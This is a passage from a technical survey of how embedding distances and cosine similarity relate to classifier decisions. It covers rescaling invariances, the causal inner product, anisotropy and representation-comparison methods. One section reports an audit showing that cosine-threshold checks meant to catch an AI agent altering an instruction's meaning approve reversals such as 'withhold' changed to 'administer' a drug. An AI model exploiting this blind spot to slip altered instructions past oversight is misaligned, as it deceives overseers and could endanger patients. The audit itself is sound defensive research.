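| $(1, 1)$ | 0.77 | $(0.1, 1)$ | 0.77 | flag |

The original and rescaled versions compute the same function from comments to probabilities, but the rewording that changed the decision has the higher cosine in the original version and the lower one in the rescaled version. An analyst using the rescaled version would report that the decision changed where the similarity fell sharply.

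*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states a known result for softmax models without biases. Suppose two models have embeddings of the same dimension and give the same probabilities on all inputs and labels. If one model's embeddings span the whole space, and so do the differences between its label vectors, then an invertible matrix turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The two models therefore share any property that such a matrix preserves, such as whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of inputs, but lengths and angles can differ. A language model can easily meet the condition on label vectors, since it has far more tokens than dimensions. A classifier with two labels and hundreds of dimensions can't meet it, and its embeddings can vary even more without changing the outputs, because changes in nearly every direction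 don't affect the readout.

The guarantee can also fail when the probabilities are only nearly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose average KL divergence is arbitrarily small, but whose embeddings no matrix can bring close together. They start with a model whose input embeddings form clusters, each near the vector of its own label, and create a second model by rearranging the clusters and label vectors together. Lengthening the label vectors then makes both models almost certain of the same labels but leaves their embeddings as different as before. The networks they trained on CIFAR-10 also had dissimilar embeddings despite performing similarly well, apparently for an analogous reason.

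Similar scores guarantee more about two models' embeddings than similar probabilities do. The 2026 paper proves that if two models' scores, centred for each input, differ little on average, then their embeddings are nearly related by a linear map. If no label's probability ever falls below some $\tau$, the KL divergence between the models also limits the difference in scores, but the bound on the squared difference is $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 100 labels, $\tau$ is at most 0.01 and this factor is at least 8,400, so the bound is too loose to be of much use.

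### The training objective chooses a scale

If the outputs don't determine the scale of each coordinate, something in training must. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) works out what does for matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict which items a user will want. The data are a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$. The rows of $XA$ are the users' embeddings, the rows of $B$ are the items' embeddings, and the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding is the prediction. Practitioners often use the cosine between two items' embeddings to measure how similar the items are.

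Multiply one coordinate of every user's embedding by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every item's by 10, and the predictions stay the same while the cosines change. Whether training permits this depends on the penalty it uses to keep the model from overfitting. One common objective puts the penalty on the product of the two matrices,

$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2,$$

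and since it depends only on the product, it has the same value for every rescaling. Another penalises the embeddings of users and items separately:

$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 \right).$$

This objective determines the scale of each coordinate. If a coordinate contributes $p$ to the users' term and $q$ to the items' term, rescaling it by $d$ changes the sum to $d^2 p + q/d^2$, which is lowest at a single positive value of $d$. The only remaining freedom is rotation, which doesn't change cosines.

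The penalty on the product allows a wide range of rescalings. When the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, so no item appears similar to any other. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained embeddings with 50 dimensions. Three moderate rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items. This objective matters in practice because in linear models it is equivalent to training with random omissions from the input (dropout), and it often predicts new data better than the separate penalties do.

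Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the fault lies with the training, not the cosine. If training holds the embeddings to length one, as it does in CLIP, their coordinates can't be rescaled freely, because that would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special arrangements. For example, the four label vectors used above, shortened to length one, can be rescaled and still have length one, but their cosine moves from $-0.8$ to 0.83. The argument holds when there are enough items in varied positions to rule out such exceptions.

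Most classifiers don't train with embeddings of length one. They often use weight decay, a penalty on the size of each layer's weights, which works like the separate penalties and favours some scales over others. The cosine can then have a definite value, but one that partly reflects the penalty. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the scale their separate penalties select is the best for measuring similarity. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers can have different penalties. Even within one trained network, the cosine depends on where you measure it. Many language models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the readout, and a cosine taken before that multiplication generally differs from one taken after it.

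### The causal inner product

Another response is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that gives the same value in all equivalent models. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed such a measure for label vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), which studies the idea that language models encode concepts as directions. As *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues, this idea is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. "Perpendicular" has no fixed meaning until one makes that choice. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, describes the difficulty using the two freedoms above, noting that softmax gives the same output if one shifts all the label vectors and then applies any invertible matrix to them, provided that the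 embeddings get the compensating matrix.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose among the possibilities by asking that unrelated concepts be perpendicular. Two concepts are *causally separable* if an intervention on one doesn't affect the other. Whether a word is English or French and whether it is male or female are plausible examples. A direction in embedding space represents a concept, on Xiong's account, if moving along it makes the concept more probable and leaves the probability of every causally separable concept unchanged. The resulting *causal inner product* of two vectors $u$ and $v$ in the space of label vectors is

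$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the label vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying all vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, an operation known as whitening, and then taking the ordinary dot product gives the same result.

For differences between label vectors, which represent concepts such as "English to French", this quantity is a fact about the function. A shift cancels in every difference. If a matrix $M$ multiplies all the label vectors, the covariance becomes $M \Sigma M^\top$, and

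$$(Mu)^\top (M \Sigma M^\top)^{-1} (Mv) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

Using the word "causal" here requires a further assumption. The numbers $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} w_y$ and $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} w_y$ can measure two concepts in a word's label vector $w_y$, and their covariance across the vocabulary is exactly $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$. Two concepts are therefore perpendicular when their measurements are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. To read perpendicular concepts as causally separable, one has to assume that concepts which can vary independently are also uncorrelated among the words in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary in which most French tokens were also formal would violate this assumption, even if a writer could choose language and formality separately.

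The matching measure for the displacement $d$ of an input's embedding is $\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma\, d}$. Since $w_y \cdot d$ is the change in label $y$'s score, this is the standard deviation of the score changes across labels, and it is the same for equivalent models. $\Sigma$ is the same kind of matrix as the Fisher information at the readout, but it weights every label equally. In the invented classifier, with or without the engineer's rescaling, the measure equals 1 for the rewording that changed the decision and 0 for the one that moved the embedding by 9. Like the Fisher measure, it leaves out the margin.

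Tests of the causal inner product in 2026 gave mixed results. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of the 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages. They did this by averaging the differences between the label vectors of translated words. In Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, when two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually close to perpendicular. This is weak evidence on its own because, as Marinov and colleagues note, whitened directions in a high-dimensional space can be nearly perpendicular anyway. They put more weight on the exceptions, which followed known similarities between languages. Adding the directions to the models' states shifted the odds of the corresponding words but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

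In a 2025 follow-up, Park and colleagues predicted that, after whitening, the vector of a broad category is perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector of any narrower category inside it. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this on mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, where the definitions settle which category contains which. The prediction failed. The cosine should have been 0 but was between $-0.67$ and $-0.68$, close to the $-0.70$ for random pairs of concepts. If the two concepts' own vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be $-0.71$, so by this measure a category and its subcategory looked almost as unrelated as two concepts picked at random. Gangloff built the vectors from hidden states averaged over texts, and many of the concepts have names of several tokens,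 so the result is stronger evidence against extending the method to such concepts than against the original proposal for label vectors.

### Distances from a separate encoder

Under some conditions, a small distance in a separate sentence encoder limits how far the classifier's own embedding can have moved. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, derive the limit for small edits. Let $u$ describe an edit near a given text, and let $J_P$ and $J_M$ be the Jacobians that turn it into a movement of the encoder's embedding and of the classifier's. Then, approximately,

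$$\lVert J_M u \rVert^2 \leq \lambda^* \lVert J_P u \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the largest ratio of the two squared movements over all edits considered.

Suppose that, near one comment on the invented website, making the text ruder moves both embeddings equally, while making it more sarcastic moves the classifier's embedding ten times as far as the encoder's. If the two kinds of edit move each embedding in perpendicular directions, $\lambda^*$ is 100. Two encoder embeddings of length one with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so the classifier's embedding may have moved by as much as 2, twice the safe radius of the comment at $(10, 1)$. If sarcasm doesn't move the encoder's embedding at all, $\lambda^*$ is infinite and the cosine puts no limit on how far the classifier's embedding may have moved.

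The factor also varies from text to text, so a single similarity threshold for a whole dataset allows different amounts of movement on different texts. A large encoder distance doesn't guarantee a large movement in the classifier unless the classifier responds to every edit that changes the encoder's output. Calculating $\lambda^*$ requires the classifier's Jacobian, and an analyst with enough access to compute that could usually measure the classifier's own embeddings directly.

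### Comparing whole models

Researchers also compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by the similarities among many inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the similarity of every pair of inputs within each system, which gives one table per system, and then correlates the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the systems through covariances. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, gives its linear form as

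$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{12} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Sigma_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert \Sigma_2 \rVert_F},$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of embeddings, $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between the sets, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both methods ignore rotations, so they don't require the coordinates of the two systems to match. They don't ignore the other invertible matrices that leave a classifier's outputs unchanged.

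*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the consequences exactly for networks with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, leaves the output unchanged for every input. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden embeddings, the table of similarities changes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top Q H$. These tables differ unless $Q$ acts on the embeddings like a rotation or reflection. Networks that solve a task equally well can therefore have almost any similarities, and Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden embeddings of one such network in the shape of an elephant.

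When networks drifted at random among these solutions, the RSA correlations between them fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The correlations were steady only among solutions that minimise either the size of the weights or the combined size of the embeddings and readout weights. Each requirement completely determines the similarities, but the two produce different similarities, so networks that compute the same function don't match perfectly if they meet different requirements.

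Conversely, identical embeddings can still lead to different behaviour, because the readouts can differ. Sweeney proves that two tasks can have exactly the same embeddings, and so a CKA of 1, while training on them would push the readout's weights in perpendicular directions. One experiment kept the prompts fixed and changed only the words used as labels. A measure based on the embeddings alone picked the best task to train on first in 20% of cases, the chance level, while one that also used the model's errors picked it in 66.7%.

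Braun and colleagues then trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They made its embeddings of 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. It is also possible to change such a network's embeddings while keeping its outputs exactly the same. For example, one can add a hidden unit that responds to the input in any way and give it a weight of zero in the next layer. The new unit affects the distances between embeddings but not the outputs, like the first coordinate of the invented moderation classifier.

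Braun and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary training doesn't produce patterns like the elephant. In their linear networks, resistance to noise in the weights required embeddings that reflect the task, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input did not. The digit network, which they had trained from small initial weights, also had similarities that followed the ten digits before they reshaped it. Training that favours small or robust weights may therefore give a network meaningful distances. An analyst still has to show that the distances are meaningful in the network under study, because its outputs don't guarantee it.

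## What does an embedding distance mostly respond to?

In many trained networks, embedding distances depend mainly on a few coordinates with unusually large values. For text inputs, they also depend heavily on how many words an edit replaces. Neither factor reliably predicts the label, so the distance can be large for an edit that hardly matters to the classifier and small for one that reverses the meaning.

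### A few large coordinates

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

In the invented moderation classifier, the cosine between $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ is 0.98. The first coordinate contributes $100/101$ and the second $-1/101$. If every comment on the website had a first coordinate of 10 and a second between $-1$ and 1, any two comments would have a cosine of at least 0.98, even if the classifier flagged one and allowed the other.

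Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, applied this sum to four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and averaged each coordinate's term. Random pairs had a high average cosine in the late layers, which is called *anisotropy*. In layer 11 of XLNet's 12, the average was 0.981, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6% of it. In the last layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

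A coordinate with a large but constant value would raise all the cosines without changing which pairs are more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and checked how well the new cosines matched the old ones. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. A few coordinates thus largely determined which pairs counted as similar. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

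Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the same coordinates also determined the output by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. In the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Large coordinates often had more effect than ordinary ones, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

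Other studies found that large coordinates matter more. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, cites work by Kovaleva and colleagues in which removing these coordinates from BERT worsened its performance. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Macocco and colleagues that such coordinates in the last layer add a constant amount to the scores of frequent tokens. A constant addition affects every prediction, but it can't explain why two versions of an input received different predictions.

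### Newer models

Recent work still finds anisotropy in embeddings. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured the angles between the embeddings of 128 randomly chosen Wikidata entities in GPT2-Large, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In all three models and across layers, the angles were systematically shifted away from the roughly 90 degrees expected of unrelated vectors. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a dominant direction that all the embeddings share. Changing the number of entities barely changed the centre of the distribution. These models are no longer new, but *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a study of 21 multilingual models, found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs at the layers where the languages appeared to share most.

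The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large language models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were between 30 and 40. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while it took hundreds of directions in models without such values.

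Even within one model, the distance depends on which vectors the analyst compares. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, through Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. The average cosine between sentences was 0.9999 for the final states and 0.453 for the model's outputs averaged over each sentence. A cosine of 0.99 between an input and its rewording would mean that the two are unusually different if it came from final states, but very similar if it came from averaged outputs. A cosine therefore needs a baseline from unrelated inputs, taken from the same place in the same model.

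### Standardisation

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred remedy is to standardise each coordinate. Over a large sample of embeddings, one calculates the coordinate's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then replaces its value $x_i$ with

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of a large coordinate, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces that coordinate's influence on the differences between inputs. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, subtracting the mean alone gave little improvement because the largest coordinates also varied the most.

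They tested the remedy against human ratings of how similar two words are. Standardisation improved the match in nearly every layer of all four models, except in the early layers of BERT. Earlier researchers had found that the late layers match human ratings poorly and concluded that those layers lose information about word meaning. After standardisation, the late layers matched about as well as the middle layers, so they still contained the information, but a few coordinates had obscured it.

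Parupudi tested a similar idea on 19 text encoders, measuring anisotropy as the share of variance in the most variable coordinate. In GPT-2 this share was 41%, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. On the nine encoders with a high share, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's average rank correlation with human labels from 0.324 to 0.417. It also erased 87% of the advantage that metrics less sensitive to large coordinates had over cosine, while removing ten random directions erased only 10%. On the other ten encoders, most of them trained to place similar texts close together, cosine was already as good as any alternative, and removing the leading directions made it slightly worse. These directions can evidently carry useful information, so removing them is not a safe default.

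Hu and colleagues use a stronger correction, which works much like the causal inner product but with embeddings in place of label vectors. They replace each dot product $u^\top v$ in the cosine with $u^\top S v$, and estimate the matrix $S = (\mathbb{E}[kk^\top])^{-1}$ from 100,000 embeddings $k$ of Wikipedia text. The angles between embeddings then centre near 90 degrees, partly because of the algebra. With this matrix, the average squared length of an embedding equals the number of dimensions, while the average product of two independent embeddings can't exceed 1. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine must therefore be close to zero for text similar to the Wikipedia sample. The more informative result is that the pairs with the highest corrected similarity were still mostly related in meaning.

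None of these corrections uses the readout. Suppose that, across the comments on the invented website, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 9 and the second a standard deviation of 1. After standardisation, the rewording that changed the decision, which moved the comment by $(0, -2)$, has a length of 2, and the one that moved it by $(-9, 0)$ has a length of 1. But a rewording that moved the first coordinate by 27 would have a length of 3 and still not affect the score. Standardisation divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which need not reflect the coordinate's effect on the label.

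### Simple features take up more of the embedding

A distance can also favour some kinds of information over others even when no single coordinate causes this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both properties perfectly and reported each through its own output, so the two played the same role at the last step.

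The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the embeddings just before the readout each property could explain. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy property explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

These shares of variance can be converted into distances. If a yes-or-no property is true of half the inputs, and the average embeddings of the two halves differ by a vector $\delta$, the property explains a variance of $\lVert \delta \rVert^2 / 4$. A property that explains ten times as much variance as another therefore has a $\delta$ that is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long. On average, changing the easy property moves the embedding about three times as far along its $\delta$ as changing the hard property does along its own, although each change reverses exactly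 one output.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network devotes as much variance to the hard property as to the easy one but spreads it over the separate patterns of the four entries. They measured the variance that all the patterns together could explain. A large gap between the two properties remained when the network had learned both at the same time, and it disappeared only when the network had learned the hard property first. The bias therefore comes partly from the order of learning, since networks usually learn simple properties first, and partly from the many ways a network can compute a complicated one.

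An intervention confirmed that the network used both directions. Adding or subtracting the difference between a property's average "yes" and "no" embeddings reversed the answers for that property without changing the others, except when the change to the hard property was extremely large. Much smaller changes were enough to reverse the hard answers, so in this network the property with the smaller effect on distance was easier to reverse.

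Properties that were true of 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were true of 50%. Some of this gap follows from how explained variance is calculated. A property that is true of a share $p$ of the inputs explains a variance of $p(1-p)\lVert \delta \rVert^2$, so with the same $\delta$, the rarer property would explain only 36% as much. This comparison is therefore less informative about distances than the one between easy and hard properties.

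The bias towards simple features isn't universal. When image networks were trained to report colour, texture and shape, colour, the easiest of the three, accounted for the most variance in the embeddings of ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, shape accounted for the most, although it was the hardest. When each property had only two possible answers and the pictures contained more objects, colour and texture accounted for more of the variance in ResNets than shape did. Some small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout ended with a slight bias towards the hard property. An analyst can't assume that distance understates a particular classifier's complicated features, or that it weights features by how much the classifier uses them.

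### Wanted and unwanted parts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe the same problem from the side of the input. They criticise studies that take a distance between texts as a measure of something else, such as novelty or creativity, without testing whether it is one. Suppose that an ideal encoder stores the property of interest in one block of coordinates, $c$, and everything else, such as topic and style, in another block, $z$. For two texts, the cosine is then

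$$\frac{c \cdot c' + z \cdot z'}{\sqrt{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert z \rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert c' \rVert^2 + \lVert z' \rVert^2}}$$

and the squared Euclidean distance is

$$\lVert c - c' \rVert^2 + \lVert z - z' \rVert^2.$$

If $z$ is much longer than $c$, the cosine mostly measures whether the texts share a topic and style. In the invented classifier, the first coordinate could stand for topic and the second for rudeness. The move from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$ then changes the comment from rude to polite, but the shared topic keeps the cosine high. Euclidean distance avoids this problem because the shared topic cancels when the vectors are subtracted. But it includes any change of topic in full, so the move from $(10, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, which leaves the rudeness unchanged, has a squared distance of 81, all of it from $z$.

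Real embeddings are harder to interpret because the two kinds of information may share coordinates. If they overlap, the squared distance has another term, $2(c - c') \cdot (z - z')$, which can be positive or negative. Li and colleagues also argue that training on text alone can't guarantee a separation, since a rotated set of underlying factors can explain the same data equally well. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so this argument matters more for interpreting single coordinates than for interpreting distances. The formulas above show that the distance would not be a measure of $c$ even if the separation were perfect.

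Word frequency is one unwanted influence on embedding distance. Parupudi cites Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2022 that cosine is unreliable for very frequent words. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that the leading directions of word embeddings encode frequency rather than meaning. So replacing a common word with a rare synonym could move an embedding along a direction that dominates the distance.

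Li and colleagues also list text length. If a model averages the vectors of a text's $n$ tokens, an edit that changes only one of them, from $t$ to $t'$, moves the average by $(t' - t)/n$. The same edit therefore moves the embedding of a ten-token comment ten times as far as that of a hundred-token one. In a transformer the other tokens' vectors change too, so the ratio is only approximate, but the largest distances in a study that pools short and long texts may still come from the short ones.

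### Word overlap and meaning

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) examines how far wording determines the cosine. It is an audit of software that embeds two texts with a separate sentence encoder and compares their cosine with a fixed threshold. Developers use such checks to remove duplicate documents, reuse stored answers, and make sure that an AI agent hasn't changed an instruction's meaning while rewriting it. The checks rely on the assumption that texts with a high cosine mean the same thing.

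People usually reverse an instruction by changing or adding a word or two, but a faithful restatement may replace nearly every word. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the original instruction was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for complete but faithful rewrites, so a measure of wording would rate the reversals as more similar to the original.

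To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each original sentence. Two kept the meaning and two reversed it, and in each case one variant kept most of the original words while the other used different ones. With ten originals for each of two tasks, this gave 80 pairs of an original and a variant. One task was to judge whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to judge whether a rewrite had respected a constraint. Frias ran the pairs through nine encoder configurations based on seven trained models.

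The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 1 means the same-meaning pair always has the higher cosine, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the opposite-meaning pair always does. For the comparison of wording, AUROC is the probability that a pair with high overlap has a higher cosine than a pair with low overlap.

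| Comparison | What differs | AUROC across encoders and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites in new words against reversals in nearly the same words | meaning and wording | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same meaning against opposite meaning, at matched overlap | meaning | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High overlap against low overlap, with the same relation in meaning | wording | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The first row imitates the way people naturally write test cases, and its AUROC was exactly zero in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. When overlap was matched, in the second row, most encoders did better than chance, so the zeros don't mean that the encoders represent opposites as more alike than paraphrases. The median AUROC with matched overlap was 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other. The near-perfect scores in the third row partly reflect the extreme contrast in wording in Frias's design. When the difference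 in overlap was much smaller, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

Frias also audited a check used in one agent system. The check was meant to raise an alarm if the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning and 15 faithful rewrites, and it raised no alarm for any of them. The lowest cosine among the 56 edits was 0.832, well above the threshold. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a sentence about patients with chest tightness left a cosine of 0.9608.

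No threshold raised the check's balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken instructions that a check catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes, so a check that approves everything scores 0.5. Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were among the hardest edits to detect, harder than plain negation.

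Three repairs also failed. Each faced two sets of edits, the second written in a separate session without access to the first.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the encoder that did best in the audit (balanced accuracy) | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with word overlap (balanced accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model trained to detect contradiction (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

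Frias had predicted that the second repair would work, but that repair depended on a stable relation between overlap and meaning, and the relation changed with the writing. Faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second. The scores are also rough, since the first set contained only five faithful rewrites and a different result on one of them would change the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

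The audit is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design. One person labelled all the pairs, and one model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software or medicine. The exact AUROCs would probably change with other texts. The reversal in the first row is more likely to hold, because it appeared with every encoder and follows from a difference in how people write reversals and restatements. Frias also cites a 2019 study of biomedical texts by Blagec and colleagues, in which negated sentence pairs scored higher than genuinely similar ones on every model tested.

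This weakens some of the checks that researchers run on their materials. The dialect versions of sentences described earlier had cosines above 0.98 with the originals, but one of Frias's meaning-breaking edits scored 0.9997. A high cosine is good evidence that the wording stayed close, but weaker evidence that the meaning did. If the edits that change the label are small, deliberate reversals and the edits that keep it are loose paraphrases, the larger distances could belong to the unchanged decisions. If all the edits are paraphrases, a larger distance may only reflect heavier rewriting. Frias tested sentence encoders, so the size of the effect inside a particular classifier still has to be measured.

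### When cosine follows a feature

The audit also contains the best evidence in favour of cosine. When Frias compared complete reversals with paraphrases that had the same overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest encoders had AUROCs of 0.90 on the first task and 0.79 and 0.82 on the second. Their embeddings did carry information about the reversal. A single threshold couldn't use this information, because an encoder's best cut-off differed by a median of 0.26 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, and the software didn't take overlap into account.

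Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which cosine follows the structure of a feature exactly. They consider features with a natural distance between values, such as the number of days between two dates, and assume that the model represents each value by its own vector of length one. Nearby values have nearby vectors, so the vectors for all the dates form a continuous loop. They also assume that for nearby values $a$ and $b$, the cosine between the vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$ depends only on the distance $D$ between the values:

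$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = g(D^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2(1 - \cos)$. Since $g(0) = 1$, for small $D$ this gives

$$\lVert v_a - v_b \rVert^2 \approx -2g'(0)\, D^2.$$

Each small step in the feature therefore moves the vector by a constant, $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$, times the step's size. Adding up the steps gives Modell and colleagues' theorem that any path along the curve of vectors is that constant times as long as the corresponding path through the feature's values.

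Modell and colleagues tested this on embeddings of the dates of the year from an OpenAI model. Distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, distances did not fit the plain difference in years, but they had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a logarithmic scale that gives more room to recent years. They introduced this scale only after the plain difference had failed, so the result for years supports the theory less strongly than the result for dates, and the evidence for colours was weaker still.

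The relation between cosine and distance holds only for nearby values. For dates far apart in the year, distance along the loop still followed the number of days between them, but the cosine didn't. The feature also has to be isolated from the rest of the embedding. For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues kept only the few directions in which the embeddings varied most. For years, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split embeddings into separate features. An ordinary rewording can change tone, length, vocabulary and meaning at once, and the theorem doesn't relate the cosine between two full embeddings to any one of these.

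## How well do distances predict changed decisions?

In the most detailed record so far, embedding distance was a poor guide to which edits would change a classifier's decision. It does better at ranking groups, such as kinds of edit or training tasks. The margin on the original input often predicts changes well without running the model again, so distance is useful as a predictor only if combining it with the margin predicts changes better than the margin alone.

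### Single edits

The data come from *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, an October 2026 study of a network that reads each recording as a grid of counts, with one row for every 5 milliseconds. For each of 100 recordings, the study made every version in which a single count moves to a neighbouring time step, 725,070 in all, and ran the classifier on each. The study controlled the edits and measured how far each one moved the embedding, but did not control that distance. The label changed in 25,820 versions, or 3.6%.

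The study divides the distance each embedding moved in the network's last block by the length of the original embedding. The median relative distance was 0.65 for versions that kept their label and 0.70 for those that changed from a correct label to a wrong one. A quarter of the versions that kept their label moved by more than 0.673. The published quartiles imply that only 5% to 8% of all versions that moved this far changed label, not much more than the 3.6% overall.

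For each recording, the study also calculated how well the distance ranked that recording's versions by their effect on the output. The table gives the median rank correlation over the 100 recordings. The margin here is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score.

| Versions included | Movement of all scores | Absolute margin change | Signed margin change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
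| Those with some internal change | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Those with some internal change and the same label | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The fall from 0.34 to 0.05 comes from the 81,309 versions that left the last block unchanged. Their margins didn't change either, so they rank lowest on both measures and create a correlation by themselves. Among the versions that moved the embedding, distance was almost useless for ranking changes in the margin. This may be partly because the distances were so similar, since half of the versions that kept their label moved by 0.61 to 0.67. Edits of more varied sizes might give a stronger correlation.

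The signed correlation would be near zero even under good conditions, because a distance has no sign. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a displacement of length $D$ points in a random direction in $n$ dimensions. For large $n$, its dot product with $a$, the difference between the label vectors, is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert a \rVert D / \sqrt{n}$. The label changes if this product falls below $-m$, so

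$$P(\text{change}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,R}{D}\right),$$

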